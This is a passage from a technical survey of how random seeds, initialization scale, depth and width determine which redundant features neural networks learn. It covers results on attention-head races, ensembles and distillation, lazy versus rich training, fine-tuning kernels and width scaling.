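where $\tau$ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. With $u = w^L$, this is the growth law of the worked model. For two layers, it produces a long plateau followed by a rapid rise, and the time a mode needs is roughly proportional to $1/s$. Their formula also closely approximated the learning curves of a linear network that started from small random weights, and of a nonlinear network trained on the same task.

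However, the solution assumes uncorrelated input directions and starting weights that keep the modes separate. Each mode therefore has its own residual and does not compete with the others, unlike the two features in the worked model.

Saxe and colleagues also show why a single weight can reasonably represent a whole chain, at least late in training. The difference between the squares of any two weights in the same chain never changes. If two weights start at 0.01 and 0.02, then by the time the smaller reaches 0.5, the larger is only about 0.5003. But early in training, when the winner is decided, the weights in a chain can differ greatly in proportion.

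Depth can also make the starting positions more unequal. When Saxe and colleagues multiplied many random Gaussian matrices together, the product strongly amplified a few directions and almost erased most of the others. A seed could therefore give some features a large head start before training begins. Random orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect their inputs without changing their length. A network that starts with such matrices has no near-zero chains that must slowly grow, so how sharply a lead is amplified depends on how many small factors have to grow together, not just on the number of layers.

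The balance between layers can produce a winner even with only two layers. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) considered two pathways, each through one hidden neuron, learning the same linear task. They define a pathway's escaping time as the time it takes to begin learning and its hitting time as the time it takes to come close to its final value. One neuron learns the task alone if its pathway's hitting time is shorter than the other's escaping time. As the faster pathway learns, it reduces the error left for the slower one, which further delays the slower one's escape.

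In their model, a pathway's speed depends on the imbalance $\lambda$, the difference between the squares of its output and input weights. For inputs with equal variance in every direction, the pathway's strength $\omega$ obeys

$$\tau\frac{d\omega}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4\omega^2}\,(s-\omega).$$

A balanced pathway has $\lambda = 0$ and starts slowly if $\omega$ is small. At $\omega = 0.01$, a pathway with $\lambda = 1$ grows about 50 times as fast, because its large output weight lets the input weights start learning immediately. Jarvis and colleagues found that the network was more likely to rely on a single neuron when the faster pathway was much more imbalanced than the slower one. Increasing the slower pathway's imbalance made this less likely.

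They then trained a network to compress and reconstruct pictures of three-dimensional shapes, varying the relative scale of its early and final weights. With smaller early weights and larger final ones, individual internal units corresponded more closely to single properties of the pictures, while reconstruction quality stayed similar. They ran only four seeds per setting and call the result preliminary. The experiment concerns how a network divides work among its units and does not test which of two redundant properties controls a decision.

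### A race among attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select information from an input and pass it on. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, analysed a simplified model in which three heads can all learn the same features. For each feature, a head has four trainable numbers, $q$, $k$, $v$ and $o$, and contributes

$$o\,v\tanh(qk).$$

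When $q$ and $k$ are small, this is almost exactly the product of the four numbers, so the race resembles the four-layer case. All three heads receive the same signal and differ only in their random starting weights.

Nguyen and colleagues solved the early race without assuming that the four numbers start equal. If their product starts positive, all four squares grow by the same amount, and the head escapes after a time

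$$T = \int_0^\infty \frac{dz}{2\sqrt{(q_0^2+z)(k_0^2+z)(v_0^2+z)(o_0^2+z)}},$$

where the subscript 0 marks the starting values and a common factor for the learning speed has been left out. When all four equal $w$, this reduces to $1/(2w^2)$, the deadline in the worked model with a signal of 1.

A negative product delays a head's growth because the head initially pushes the output in the wrong direction. Training first shrinks all four numbers until the smallest passes through zero and changes sign, and only then can the head start growing in the right direction. A head with fairly large starting weights can lose because of an unlucky sign. The worked model excludes this possibility by making every weight positive.

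Each head wins a given feature with probability one third. The losing heads' contributions stay of order $\alpha^4$ throughout training, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the initial weights. Making every initial weight ten times smaller means each head takes about a hundred times as long to escape, but it doesn't change the order in which they escape. This agrees with the worked model's prediction that, in a deep race, initialization scale affects the winner's margin but not which one wins. The theorem covers ordinary gradient descent with a fixed, sufficiently small step, but how small $\alpha$ must be depends on the random draw.

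Which head wins doesn't affect the intact model's predictions, because the three heads' contributions are added together, but it matters if someone removes a head. Nguyen and colleagues trained their model on two tasks that needed different weights on a shared feature, and the model learned a compromise between them. With probability 4/9, the head carrying the shared feature carried neither of the task-specific features. Removing that head eliminated nearly all the error on one task and roughly quadrupled it on the other.

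They also found that removing up to three heads from the language model SmolLM3 raised its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 83.5%, but they do not claim that the race explains this gain. Their proof assumes that feature directions are fixed and that different features do not interact. It shows how heads with the same function can separate, but not how large an advantage would reliably overcome an initial lead.

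### When the architecture supplies the advantage

In some networks, the structure gives one solution such a large advantage that random starting weights hardly matter. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies gated linear networks, in which switches determine which parts are active for each example. In its main example, each task is to send information from one of several input banks to one of several output banks. The network can fit the training data perfectly either by learning a separate pathway for each task or by sending many tasks through a shared hidden layer.

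A shared pathway learns faster because many tasks push its weights in the same direction. In the equations of *The Neural Race Reduction*, the growth rate of the hidden weights is proportional to the number of tasks that share them, and the growth rates of the input and output weights are proportional to the square root of that number. Ten input banks and ten output banks give 100 tasks. If all 100 share one pathway, the growth coefficient is 100 times that of a single-task pathway for the hidden weights and ten times for the input and output weights. In the worked three-layer race, a pathway with ten times its rival's signal loses only if the rival starts more than ten times as large.

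Testing a network on tasks left out of training shows which arrangement it has learned. A shared pathway can connect an input bank to an output bank even if training never paired them, whereas separate pathways have learned nothing about that pairing. When few combinations appeared in training, the shared solution had only a weak advantage and the networks did poorly on new ones. Once training covered about 40% of the combinations, the networks reliably learned the shared solution. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold in tasks built from altered photographs and handwritten digits.

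The shared solution won only when the initial weights were small. Networks with large initial weights still learned the training tasks but failed on new combinations, because their random initial connections persisted. The researchers also set the networks' switches by hand, so the experiments show which pathway wins once suitable pathways exist, but not whether an ordinary network would discover the same switches.

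### Wheels, windows and headlights

The clearest theorem about how a random seed determines which feature a network learns concerns image classification. A network can recognize a car by its wheels, windows or headlights, and most photographs of cars show several of these. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, call these alternative features "views". They wanted to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks often improves accuracy, even when the networks differ only in their random seeds.

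Their introductory example has two classes with two views each. Both views of the correct class appear in 80% of images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Every image also contains a faint trace of a view from the other class. A network quickly learns one view for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly. Those images then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, as in gradient starvation. The network memorizes the remaining 10% from their random noise instead of learning the second view. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

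If the two views are equally strong, the network adopts each with probability one half, depending on the seed. The seed affects which images the network gets wrong but not how many, so two networks can have the same test accuracy while relying on different features. Testing them on images that contain only one view reveals the difference.

The full theorem uses many classes, each with two views, and divides every image into patches. A small fraction $\mu$ of images shows only one view of the correct class strongly. The network scores each class by adding up the responses of a layer of neurons that scan the patches. After training, it classifies every training image correctly. With high probability, its error on new images lies between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, because for nearly every class it has learned one view and missed the other. Averaging enough networks trained independently from different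 seeds reduces the error to at most $0.001\mu$, because together they learn both views.

The theorem does not require the two views to be equally strong. Allen-Zhu and Li note that one view may be consistently stronger in the data and the seed can still reverse the order in which the network learns them. The growth law from the worked model shows how the two influences trade off. For small inputs, the response of each neuron in their network is proportional to the $q$-th power of its input. Let $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ be the largest initial correlations between the two views and any neuron for that class. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the views' strengths in the data, measured by averaging the $q$-th power of their intensity over the training images. Early in training, $\Lambda_i$ grows at a rate proportional to $S_i\Lambda_i^{q-1}$, so the first view wins approximately when

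$$\frac{\Lambda_1}{\Lambda_2} > \left(\frac{S_2}{S_1}\right)^{1/(q-2)}.$$

Here $q$ plays the same role as $L$. At $q = 4$, the value used in the main theorem, a view needs 21% more strength in the data to cancel another view's 10% lead in initial correlation. Because $S$ depends on the fourth power of intensity, making the view about 5% more intense in every image is enough. A modest difference between views can therefore outweigh a considerable initial lead. How often it does depends on how much the largest correlations vary between seeds.

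The paper also shows how to make a network learn the view it missed. In knowledge distillation, a new network learns to match the output probabilities of an existing model instead of the labels. A model that averages many networks responds to both views, and its probabilities also reflect the faint traces of other classes. A network that has learned only one view cannot reproduce those probabilities, so it has error left that learning the missing view would reduce. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the new network then learns both views. If a trained network instead learns from one other network with a different seed, and the views are equally strong, its error falls from about half of $\mu$ to at most $0.26\mu$. This is close to what we would expect if an independent coin toss decided which view each network misses, since both would miss the same view about half the time.

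Experiments on real photographs fit this account. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of ResNet-34, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The copies had a mean accuracy of 71.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, yet averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.9%. Single networks trained to match the averaged outputs reached 73.6%. Heat maps showed that different copies relied on different parts of the same car pictures.

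In another test, they gave new networks only an eighth of the internal channels of a trained classifier. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, which means many images were still recognizable from a small part of the available information. Averaging eight such networks raised accuracy to 78.8%. These results support the idea that photographs contain redundant features and that different seeds lead networks to use them differently. They don't show that each network learns one view of a class and almost completely ignores the other, as the theorem predicts.

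The proof assumes a very large number of classes, nearly perpendicular views and a network with one trained layer. It also requires the smooth response near zero, with $q$ at least 3. This requirement matches the worked model, where two factors preserve a lead and three or more amplify it. An ordinary two-layer network whose neurons respond in proportion to their inputs has only two factors, one from each layer. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect an all-or-nothing choice in that network, although additional layers can supply the missing factors.

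## Does the seed matter less when a network's features barely change?

A small lead can become a large one only if the weights grow a great deal after it appears. Weights that start large hardly need to grow, so training enters the lazy regime, in which the output changes but the network's internal features stay almost exactly as they were at initialization. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, training changes the features too. Most training runs fall between the two. A lazy network shares its prediction between redundant features, so the seed cannot make one of two closely matched features dominate almost completely, though it can still determine which contributes more.

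### Learning with a fixed kernel

When a training step corrects the output on one input, it also moves the output on others. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p},$$

where $f$ is the network's output and the sum runs over all its weights $\theta_p$. The kernel is large when nudging the same weights would move both outputs in the same direction. In the Spanish-code example, a step on a Spanish program also raises the score for X on Spanish prose, to the extent that both outputs depend on weights that respond to Spanish.

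In rich training, the kernel changes along with the weights, while in lazy training it stays constant and the network learns as a linear model would. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, measure the change with the kernel distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the initial and later kernels. A distance near zero means training is lazy.

A fixed kernel prevents a lead from feeding on itself. Suppose again that two features always agree with the label and have signals of strength $c_1$ and $c_2$. A stronger signal makes a feature's weights change faster, and it also makes each change in those weights move the output further. The feature's contribution therefore grows at a speed proportional to $c_i^2$ times the residual. Both features share the residual, so the ratio between their contributions never changes, and the first feature ends with a share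 of

$$\frac{c_1^2}{c_1^2+c_2^2}.$$

A feature with a 10% stronger signal accounts for about 55% of the prediction, and one with a signal ten times as strong accounts for 99%. A strong feature can therefore still crowd out a weak one, which is consistent with the starvation theorem that Pezeshki and colleagues proved for lazy networks.

The seed can still influence this split by making the output slightly more sensitive to one feature's weights than to the other's. One feature may also contribute more to the untrained network's output, which gives it an initial lead. If the signals are equal, training adds the same amount to both contributions and the lead stays the same, as in the pitchfork equation with $r=0$. An advantage of $a$ adds roughly $a$ to the lead when the target output is 1. The stronger feature therefore ends up with the larger contribution with probability $\Phi(a/s)$, where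 $s$ is the standard deviation of the initial lead across seeds. If $s$ is 0.05, an advantage of about 8% is enough on 95% of seeds. Researchers can remove the initial lead by pairing neurons whose outputs cancel at the start.

### The same advantage from smaller starting weights

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) solves a two-layer linear model that covers both regimes. Each feature has two chains of weights, one that adds to the output and one that subtracts from it. The chains start equal, so the output starts at zero.

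Let $p$ be the product of the two weights in each chain at the start. Training multiplies this product by $e^{c_i\nu}$ in the positive chain and by $e^{-c_i\nu}$ in the negative one. The quantity $\nu$ grows as the residual accumulates over time, and it is the same for both features. Feature $i$ therefore contributes

$$c_i\,p\left(e^{c_i\nu}-e^{-c_i\nu}\right),$$

and training ends when the two contributions add up to 1. If $p$ is large, this happens while $\nu$ is still small. The expression in brackets is then close to $2c_i\nu$, which gives the lazy split. If $p$ is tiny, $\nu$ has to become large, and a 10% difference in the exponent becomes a large difference in the result.

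The table below applies this formula to a feature with a 10% stronger signal. The last column shows the signal advantage needed to cancel a 10% head start in the other feature's weights.

| Starting product $p$ | Final share of the stronger feature | Advantage that cancels a 10% head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 10% |
| $10^{-2}$ | 61% | 4% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 71% | 2% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 85% | 1% |
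| $10^{-16}$ | 97% | 0.5% |

In Woodworth and colleagues' general account, training from very large initial weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which spreads the prediction over both features. The closer the initial weights are to zero, the closer training comes to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which uses only the feature with the stronger signal, however slight its advantage.

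In practice, networks may never get close to the second extreme. Holding the weaker feature to 1% of the prediction in this example would require $p$ to be about $3\times10^{-22}$. Woodworth and colleagues prove a similar asymmetry for their model, where a moderately large initialization is enough to come close to the lazy solution but guaranteeing the rich limit takes an exponentially small one. They suggest that this is why the rich limit has been hard to demonstrate in experiments. Adding layers makes it easier to reach.

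### A smaller start makes the seed less important at depth two

In a two-layer network, smaller starting weights reduce the seed's influence, even though they make the result more lopsided. This is because, as in the earlier race between two chains, a head start persists through training without growing, while the effect of a stronger signal builds up. Woodworth and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the extremes, where the relative sizes of the starting weights affect the lazy solution but not the rich limit.

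Suppose each feature's starting weight varies independently by about 10% from seed to seed, as in the earlier calculation. To make the larger contribution on 95% of seeds, a feature needs an advantage of about 26% in the lazy regime, 5% when $p$ is near $10^{-4}$ and 2.5% when $p$ is near $10^{-8}$. A wide lazy network can have much less variation than this, because each feature's learning speed averages over many weights.

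In the three-layer race from small weights, the decisive advantage was also about 26%. The win-probability curve is the same in both cases, but the consequences are very different when the wrong feature wins. If a lazy network narrowly favours the wrong feature, almost half of its prediction still comes from the right one, and the two nearly cancel when they conflict. A three-layer network that adopts the wrong feature may hardly respond to the right one at all.

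### What makes training lazy

Networks can also become lazy without large starting weights. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that almost any model becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough number, provided that the output starts near zero. With a multiplier of 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the same labels, so the slopes hardly change. In the two-layer model above, only the multiplier times $p$ matters. Multiplying the output by 10,000 therefore turns the 71-to-29 split at $p=10^{-4}$ back into 55 to 45.

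Earlier papers had attributed laziness to very wide networks. Chizat and colleagues found that how the output scales with width matters more than width itself. A two-layer network with $m$ hidden neurons becomes lazy as it widens if we divide the sum of the neurons' outputs by $\sqrt{m}$, but it can keep learning features if we divide by $m$.

The balance between layers also matters. Suppose each feature has one chain whose output weight starts at 1 and whose input weight starts at 0. The network's output starts at zero, yet a 10% advantage still leads to a 55-to-45 split. The output weights rise by only about a tenth during training, so the input weights learn at a nearly constant speed. In the race Jarvis and colleagues studied, imbalance helped one pathway win because that pathway was more unbalanced than its rival. If both features are equally unbalanced, neither gains a head start and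 they share the prediction.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the learning equations for wide two-layer linear networks with any degree of imbalance between the layers. The network learns the strongest patterns in the data first when the layers are balanced and the weights start small. If one layer starts much larger than the other, the network's remaining error shrinks at the same rate for strong and weak patterns. Their solution assumes that the input varies equally in every direction, which removes differences in availability between features.

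In networks with ReLU neurons, the relative size of the layers' initial weights also matters. Kunin and colleagues found that small input weights combined with large output weights can make training richer. The small input weights change direction quickly, which changes which inputs each neuron responds to, so the kernel changes even though the weights have moved very little. With large input weights and small output weights, the neurons keep their directions and training starts lazy. If the network has too few neurons to fit the data that way, it enters the rich regime later. Measuring the kernel is therefore a more reliable way to identify the regime than measuring the size or movement of the weights, which can be misleading.

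### What changes when experimenters vary feature learning

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, compared the regimes on photographs with a known shortcut. One task was to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities. Gender helped to predict the answer, because 24% of the women in the dataset but only 2% of the men were blond. Another task was to distinguish water birds from land birds, and most of the birds appeared against a matching background. The researchers started each set of networks from the same weights and multiplied the change in output by 0.5, 1 or 100. The largest factor made training almost lazy.

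Early in training, the richer networks relied more on the shortcut. When all the networks were equally accurate on images where the shortcut worked, the lazy network was more accurate on images where the shortcut failed. Later the three networks had similar accuracy, and the richer ones ended slightly more accurate on the bird photographs. This resembles the recovery of the better predictor in the three-layer race, since both training sets contained exceptions to the shortcut.

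George and colleagues also solved a small model that separates predictivity from availability. In the lazy regime, the time a feature takes to converge depends on its availability, meaning how much the input varies along it. In the rich regime, that time also depends on how strongly the feature correlates with the label. They constructed data for which the two regimes learn the examples in opposite orders. Both regimes eventually reach the same solution in this model, so a predictive advantage changes the order of learning but not the final result.

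Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) report the largest experiment on variation between seeds in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. Recurrent networks process their input one step at a time and carry information forward in an internal state. The researchers trained 50 per condition on four tasks, such as remembering the last signal on each of several channels or tracking a position from speed and direction. They controlled the strength of feature learning with a single parameter and stopped all networks on a given task at about the same training loss.

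Huang and colleagues found that with stronger feature learning, networks from different seeds had more similar internal dynamics, but their weights ended further apart. Their error also varied more between seeds outside the training conditions, when the researchers doubled the length of the trials or, in a task that required comparing two pulses, the length of the delay.

Of these results, the behavioural one is the closest to a test on conflict cases, and it is what we would expect if rich training enlarges small differences between seeds. But the average error also rose, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the richer networks overfitted the training conditions. Some of the wider spread may therefore come from larger errors. The tasks also did not include two known competing features, so we cannot estimate a win probability from the experiment.

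Training a network lazily to avoid a single winning feature can reduce its accuracy. When Chizat and colleagues made standard image classifiers lazy, the classifiers became less accurate and did no better than some classical linear methods. A lazy network can use only the features its starting weights provide, and random weights provide poor ones for difficult images.

### Is fine-tuning lazy?

A pretrained language model starts with useful features, so it may be able to learn a new task without changing them much. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this with RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. For each task, they calculated the kernel at the pretrained weights and built a classifier from it without changing the model.

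The fixed kernel was consistently nearly as accurate as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On 8 of them, fine-tuning also looked lazy, in that the kernel changed little and a linear approximation of the model recovered at least half of the improvement. The researchers set these thresholds by hand.

How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended on the prompt. To classify a film review, for example, Malladi and colleagues could add "It was" and a blank, then compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible", which turns the task into one the model can already do. When they replaced the prompt with a new output layer, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning grew from 3 percentage points to as many as 16. For sorting questions by type, the prompt was only a colon, and with 16 examples per class the kernel scored 56% and fine-tuning 80%. They prove that fine-tuning becomes lazy in very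 wide models if the pretrained model can already almost solve the task.

Their theory also covers LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each weight matrix. One starts at zero and the other at random values, much like the unbalanced chains above. If ordinary fine-tuning is lazy and the small matrices are not too narrow, LoRA is lazy too and has almost the same kernel.

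Later work on larger language models gives similar results. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes size during fine-tuning but barely changes direction, with a cosine similarity to the initial kernel that can exceed 0.99. If the kernel grows without changing direction, all features learn faster by the same factor and the split between them stays the same. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the kernel's properties to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will work.

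These measurements are too coarse to settle a near-tie. The learning speeds of two features could start equal and drift to a ratio of four to three while the kernel's cosine similarity stayed at about 0.99. Small training sets and small learning rates also favour lazy training. In one of Malladi and colleagues' tasks, sorting news by topic, the fixed kernel worked well, but the best fine-tuned model used a learning rate large enough to take training out of the lazy regime.

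If fine-tuning were completely lazy, the seed would hardly affect which feature the network adopts. Runs that start from the same pretrained weights, without a new random output layer, have the same kernel and the same initial preference between the features. With small steps and enough training, the order of the data would hardly matter either, so the pretrained model would determine the split. But in Redwood Research's near-ties, retraining the same small language model on the same data sometimes changed which feature won. In those runs, either training changed the features or its steps were too large and too few for the effect of data order to average out.

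## Do wider networks depend less on the seed?

In the race between two chains of weights, each feature had a single chain. A real layer contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and each gives every feature another random starting point. Widening the layer usually makes runs with different seeds more alike. How quickly this happens depends on whether a feature's early strength comes from all the neurons together or only from the one with the best starting point.

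### The average neuron and the luckiest neuron

Suppose first that a feature's early strength is the average of $m$ independent contributions, each varying by about as much as its mean. Averaging leaves the mean unchanged but divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{m}$, because high and low values partly cancel. The relative fluctuation is therefore about $1/\sqrt{m}$.

Now suppose that only the luckiest neuron matters, and that the neurons' initial responses to the feature follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The chance that a neuron starts above $z$ falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$. The largest of $m$ responses lies near the point where we expect about one neuron to exceed it, which is $z \approx \sqrt{2\ln m}$. Raising the threshold by a further $1/z$ leaves about a third as many neurons above it, so the maximum typically varies by about $1/z$ from seed to seed. Relative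 to its own size, that is

$$\frac{1}{z^2} \approx \frac{1}{2\ln m}.$$

Halving this spread means squaring the number of neurons.

The last two columns below show how much stronger one feature's signal must be to win on 95% of seeds. Both assume that a 10% advantage cancels a 10% head start, as in the three-layer race. The last column uses the exact distribution of the maximum because the approximation is rough at small widths.

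| Neurons $m$ | Relative spread, average | Relative spread, luckiest | Decisive advantage, average | Decisive advantage, luckiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 11% | 26% | 47% |
| $10^4$ | 1% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 20% |
| $10^6$ | 0.1% | 3.6% | 0.23% | 12% |

Which law applies depends largely on how many small factors have to grow together. A neuron in a two-layer ReLU network has only two, so training roughly preserves any lead it has over other neurons. With 10,000 neurons, the strongest starts almost four standard deviations above the mean but supplies well under 1% of the feature's total, so the total depends mainly on the average neuron.

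With three factors, the neuron that starts furthest ahead widens its lead. By the time the leading neuron out of 10,000 takes off, one that started at one standard deviation has grown by only about a third. If all the weights start small enough, the leading neuron can fit almost all of the residual by itself. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem falls under this case because the winner depends on the largest initial correlation. With their $q = 4$, the decisive advantage in the data is about 43% for 10,000 neurons per class and still 26% for a million.

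### What changes as the network widens

The seed's influence also depends on the parameterization, which is the rule for setting the initial weights, the output multiplier and the learning rate at each width. If $m$ neurons each contribute $+1$ or $-1$ to the untrained output with equal probability, their sum has a typical size of $\sqrt{m}$. The neural tangent parameterization divides this sum by $\sqrt{m}$, so the initial output has about the same size at every width. As the network widens, the kernel becomes the same for all seeds, but the initial preference between two features does not shrink. Lazy training leaves that preference in place, so a very wide lazy network can still depend on its seed unless the experimenter removes the preference at the start.

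The mean-field parameterization divides by $m$ instead, so the initial preference falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$. It also uses a higher learning rate to compensate, so the features keep changing at any width. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) also finds that, in deep linear networks, feature changes shrink as $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ under the neural tangent parameterization and stay constant under the mean-field one.

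The maximal-update parameterization extends the mean-field rule to deep networks. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) explains why initial weights and training updates need different scaling. The effects of random initial weights partly cancel, so their sum over $n$ neurons grows as $\sqrt{n}$, while updates line up with the activity they act on, so the sum of their effects grows as $n$. The maximal-update parameterization sets the initial scale and learning rate so that neither sum grows or shrinks as the network widens.

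Most practitioners use neither rule. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that the standard parameterization is still dominant, and becomes lazy at infinite width if the training steps are small. Practical networks learn features anyway, plausibly because they have finite width and take larger steps than the theory allows. Results about infinitely wide networks therefore apply to them only loosely.

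### The mean-field limit

In the mean-field limit, where the network has infinitely many neurons, each neuron behaves like an independent draw from the same random process. Neurons still start with different weights and may learn different features, but the proportion that learns each feature is the same in every run. The network's predictions at any given point in training therefore don't depend on the seed.

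Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated how much the seed still matters at finite width. They describe a network by its predictions and kernels, and show that the probability of any training history has the form $e^{NS}$, where $N$ is the width and $S$ depends on the history. As $N$ grows, one history becomes overwhelmingly likely. The variance of predictions around it is proportional to $1/N$, so their typical deviation falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The average prediction also differs from the infinite-width prediction by an amount proportional to $1/N$.

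The constant in front of $1/N$ can be large. In a two-layer linear network trained on $P$ unrelated examples, the variance of the training error is proportional to $P/N$, and the approximation fails when $P$ is comparable to $N$. When every step uses fresh data, the number of input dimensions replaces $P$. A layer of 10,000 neurons may therefore be too narrow for the theory to apply. In deeper networks, the variance also builds up from layer to layer.

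Bordelon and Pehlevan found that stronger feature learning made two-layer networks agree more closely on a test input. In the recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues, errors outside the training conditions varied more between seeds when feature learning was stronger. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two-layer calculation follows small deviations around a single typical history and doesn't cover the case where two histories are about equally likely and lead to different features. The derivation is also a theoretical physics argument, not a formal proof.

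Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested the limit on standard tasks. They trained image classifiers and transformers of many widths with the maximal-update parameterization, and compared their losses, internal features and predictions on individual test inputs. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, networks only 128 channels wide behaved almost like the widest ones for a full pass through the data. Similar agreement required a width of about 512 on ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, and about 4,000 on the text collection Wikitext-103. These widths are all within the range practitioners use.

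Networks of different widths start from different random weights, so close agreement on individual predictions means the initial weights had little effect on them. Vyas and colleagues measured the variation between seeds directly and found that it fell in inverse proportion to width. Narrow networks also had a systematic disadvantage, because even the averaged output of many narrow networks was worse than that of a single wide one.

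The agreement weakened as training continued but lasted longer in wider networks. Repeating the training data caused further differences. When half the labels in a small training set were wrong, even wide networks varied considerably between seeds. Vyas and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to a fixed training time. They also compared predictions on ordinary test data, where two redundant features would usually lead to the same prediction, so two networks could match closely on that data while relying on different features.

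### Agreement between seeds in language models

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much language models' predicted probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) differ between seeds. It covers five Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds of each.

Agreement between seeds rose and fell during training. For the first 16 steps, all the models gave every token nearly equal probability. By step 256 they had learned how common each token is, and agreement rose sharply. Between steps 256 and about 2,000 they began to use context in different ways, and agreement fell sharply even though every model kept improving. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended with about as much disagreement as they had at the start.

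Size helped more with some words than with others. Predictions for frequent words and for function words, such as "the" and "of", became similar across seeds. On rare words, the trained models disagreed more than the untrained ones had, possibly because rare words provide little evidence for choosing between different ways of using the context. The larger Pythia models are deeper as well as wider, so we cannot attribute the improvement to width alone.

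### More lottery tickets

Sometimes a network fails to learn a feature unless some neuron starts with favourable weights. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied this with sparse parity, a task in which $k$ of $n$ switches control a light and flipping any one of the $k$ changes its state. Knowing only some of the $k$ switches doesn't help predict the light, so a network gets very little guidance until it finds all of them.

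They prove a lower bound in which width, training time, data and luck can partly substitute for one another. Let $r$ be the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training steps, $\tau$ the error in the gradient and $\delta$ a probability. If

$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2\delta} \le \frac12\binom{n}{k},$$

then for at least one choice of switches, training carries no information about the answer with probability at least $1-\delta$. More data reduces $\tau$ and so helps in the same way as a larger network or longer training.

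Training a wide layer amounts to a parallel search for the right switches from many different starting weights. Some neurons happen to start with weights that make those switches learnable from fewer examples. If one neuron in a thousand does, a layer of 100 neurons contains at least one on about 10% of seeds, a layer of 1,000 on 63% and a layer of 3,000 on 95%. Edelman and colleagues ran 50 trials at each combination of width and dataset size, and found that wider networks could succeed with fewer examples. A wide network may therefore be able to learn a hard-to-find feature on almost all seeds, even if a narrow one could do so on only a few.

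Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar pattern in small transformers. They trained networks of each size from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. Widening the network gradually increased the share of successful runs, but the runs still fell into two groups. One-layer networks failed at every width. On a counting task, larger networks did worse on average over some size ranges, apparently because fewer runs succeeded.

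They also reset the last attention layer and output layer of a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5, to random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 seeds of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One could not answer in the required format, while the other scored at least as well as guessing. All the seeds of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about as well as guessing or better. But the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so size may not explain the whole difference. Raising the share of questions above 20% also made all 80 seeds of the smaller model succeed.

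### A separate race in every neuron

Modular addition is the clearest example of what happens when each neuron adopts its own feature. The task is to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$, as we do with $p = 12$ when adding hours on a clock. A network can solve it by placing the numbers around a circle and turning addition into rotation. The arrangement depends on a frequency $k$, which places each number $j$ at the angle $2\pi kj/p$. When $p$ is an odd prime, there are $(p-1)/2$ different frequencies.

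In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons on this task with $p = 23$, which allows 11 frequencies. Each neuron's random initial weights were a mixture of all 11. After training, nearly every neuron's weights followed a single frequency, and the layer as a whole contained all 11.

To explain the choice, they analysed neurons that square their input and start with small weights. For each frequency, a neuron has an input magnitude $\alpha$, an output magnitude $\beta$, and a phase for each, which says how far the wave is shifted. The output phase should be twice the input phase, and the misalignment $D$ measures how far it is from that. Early in training,

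$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

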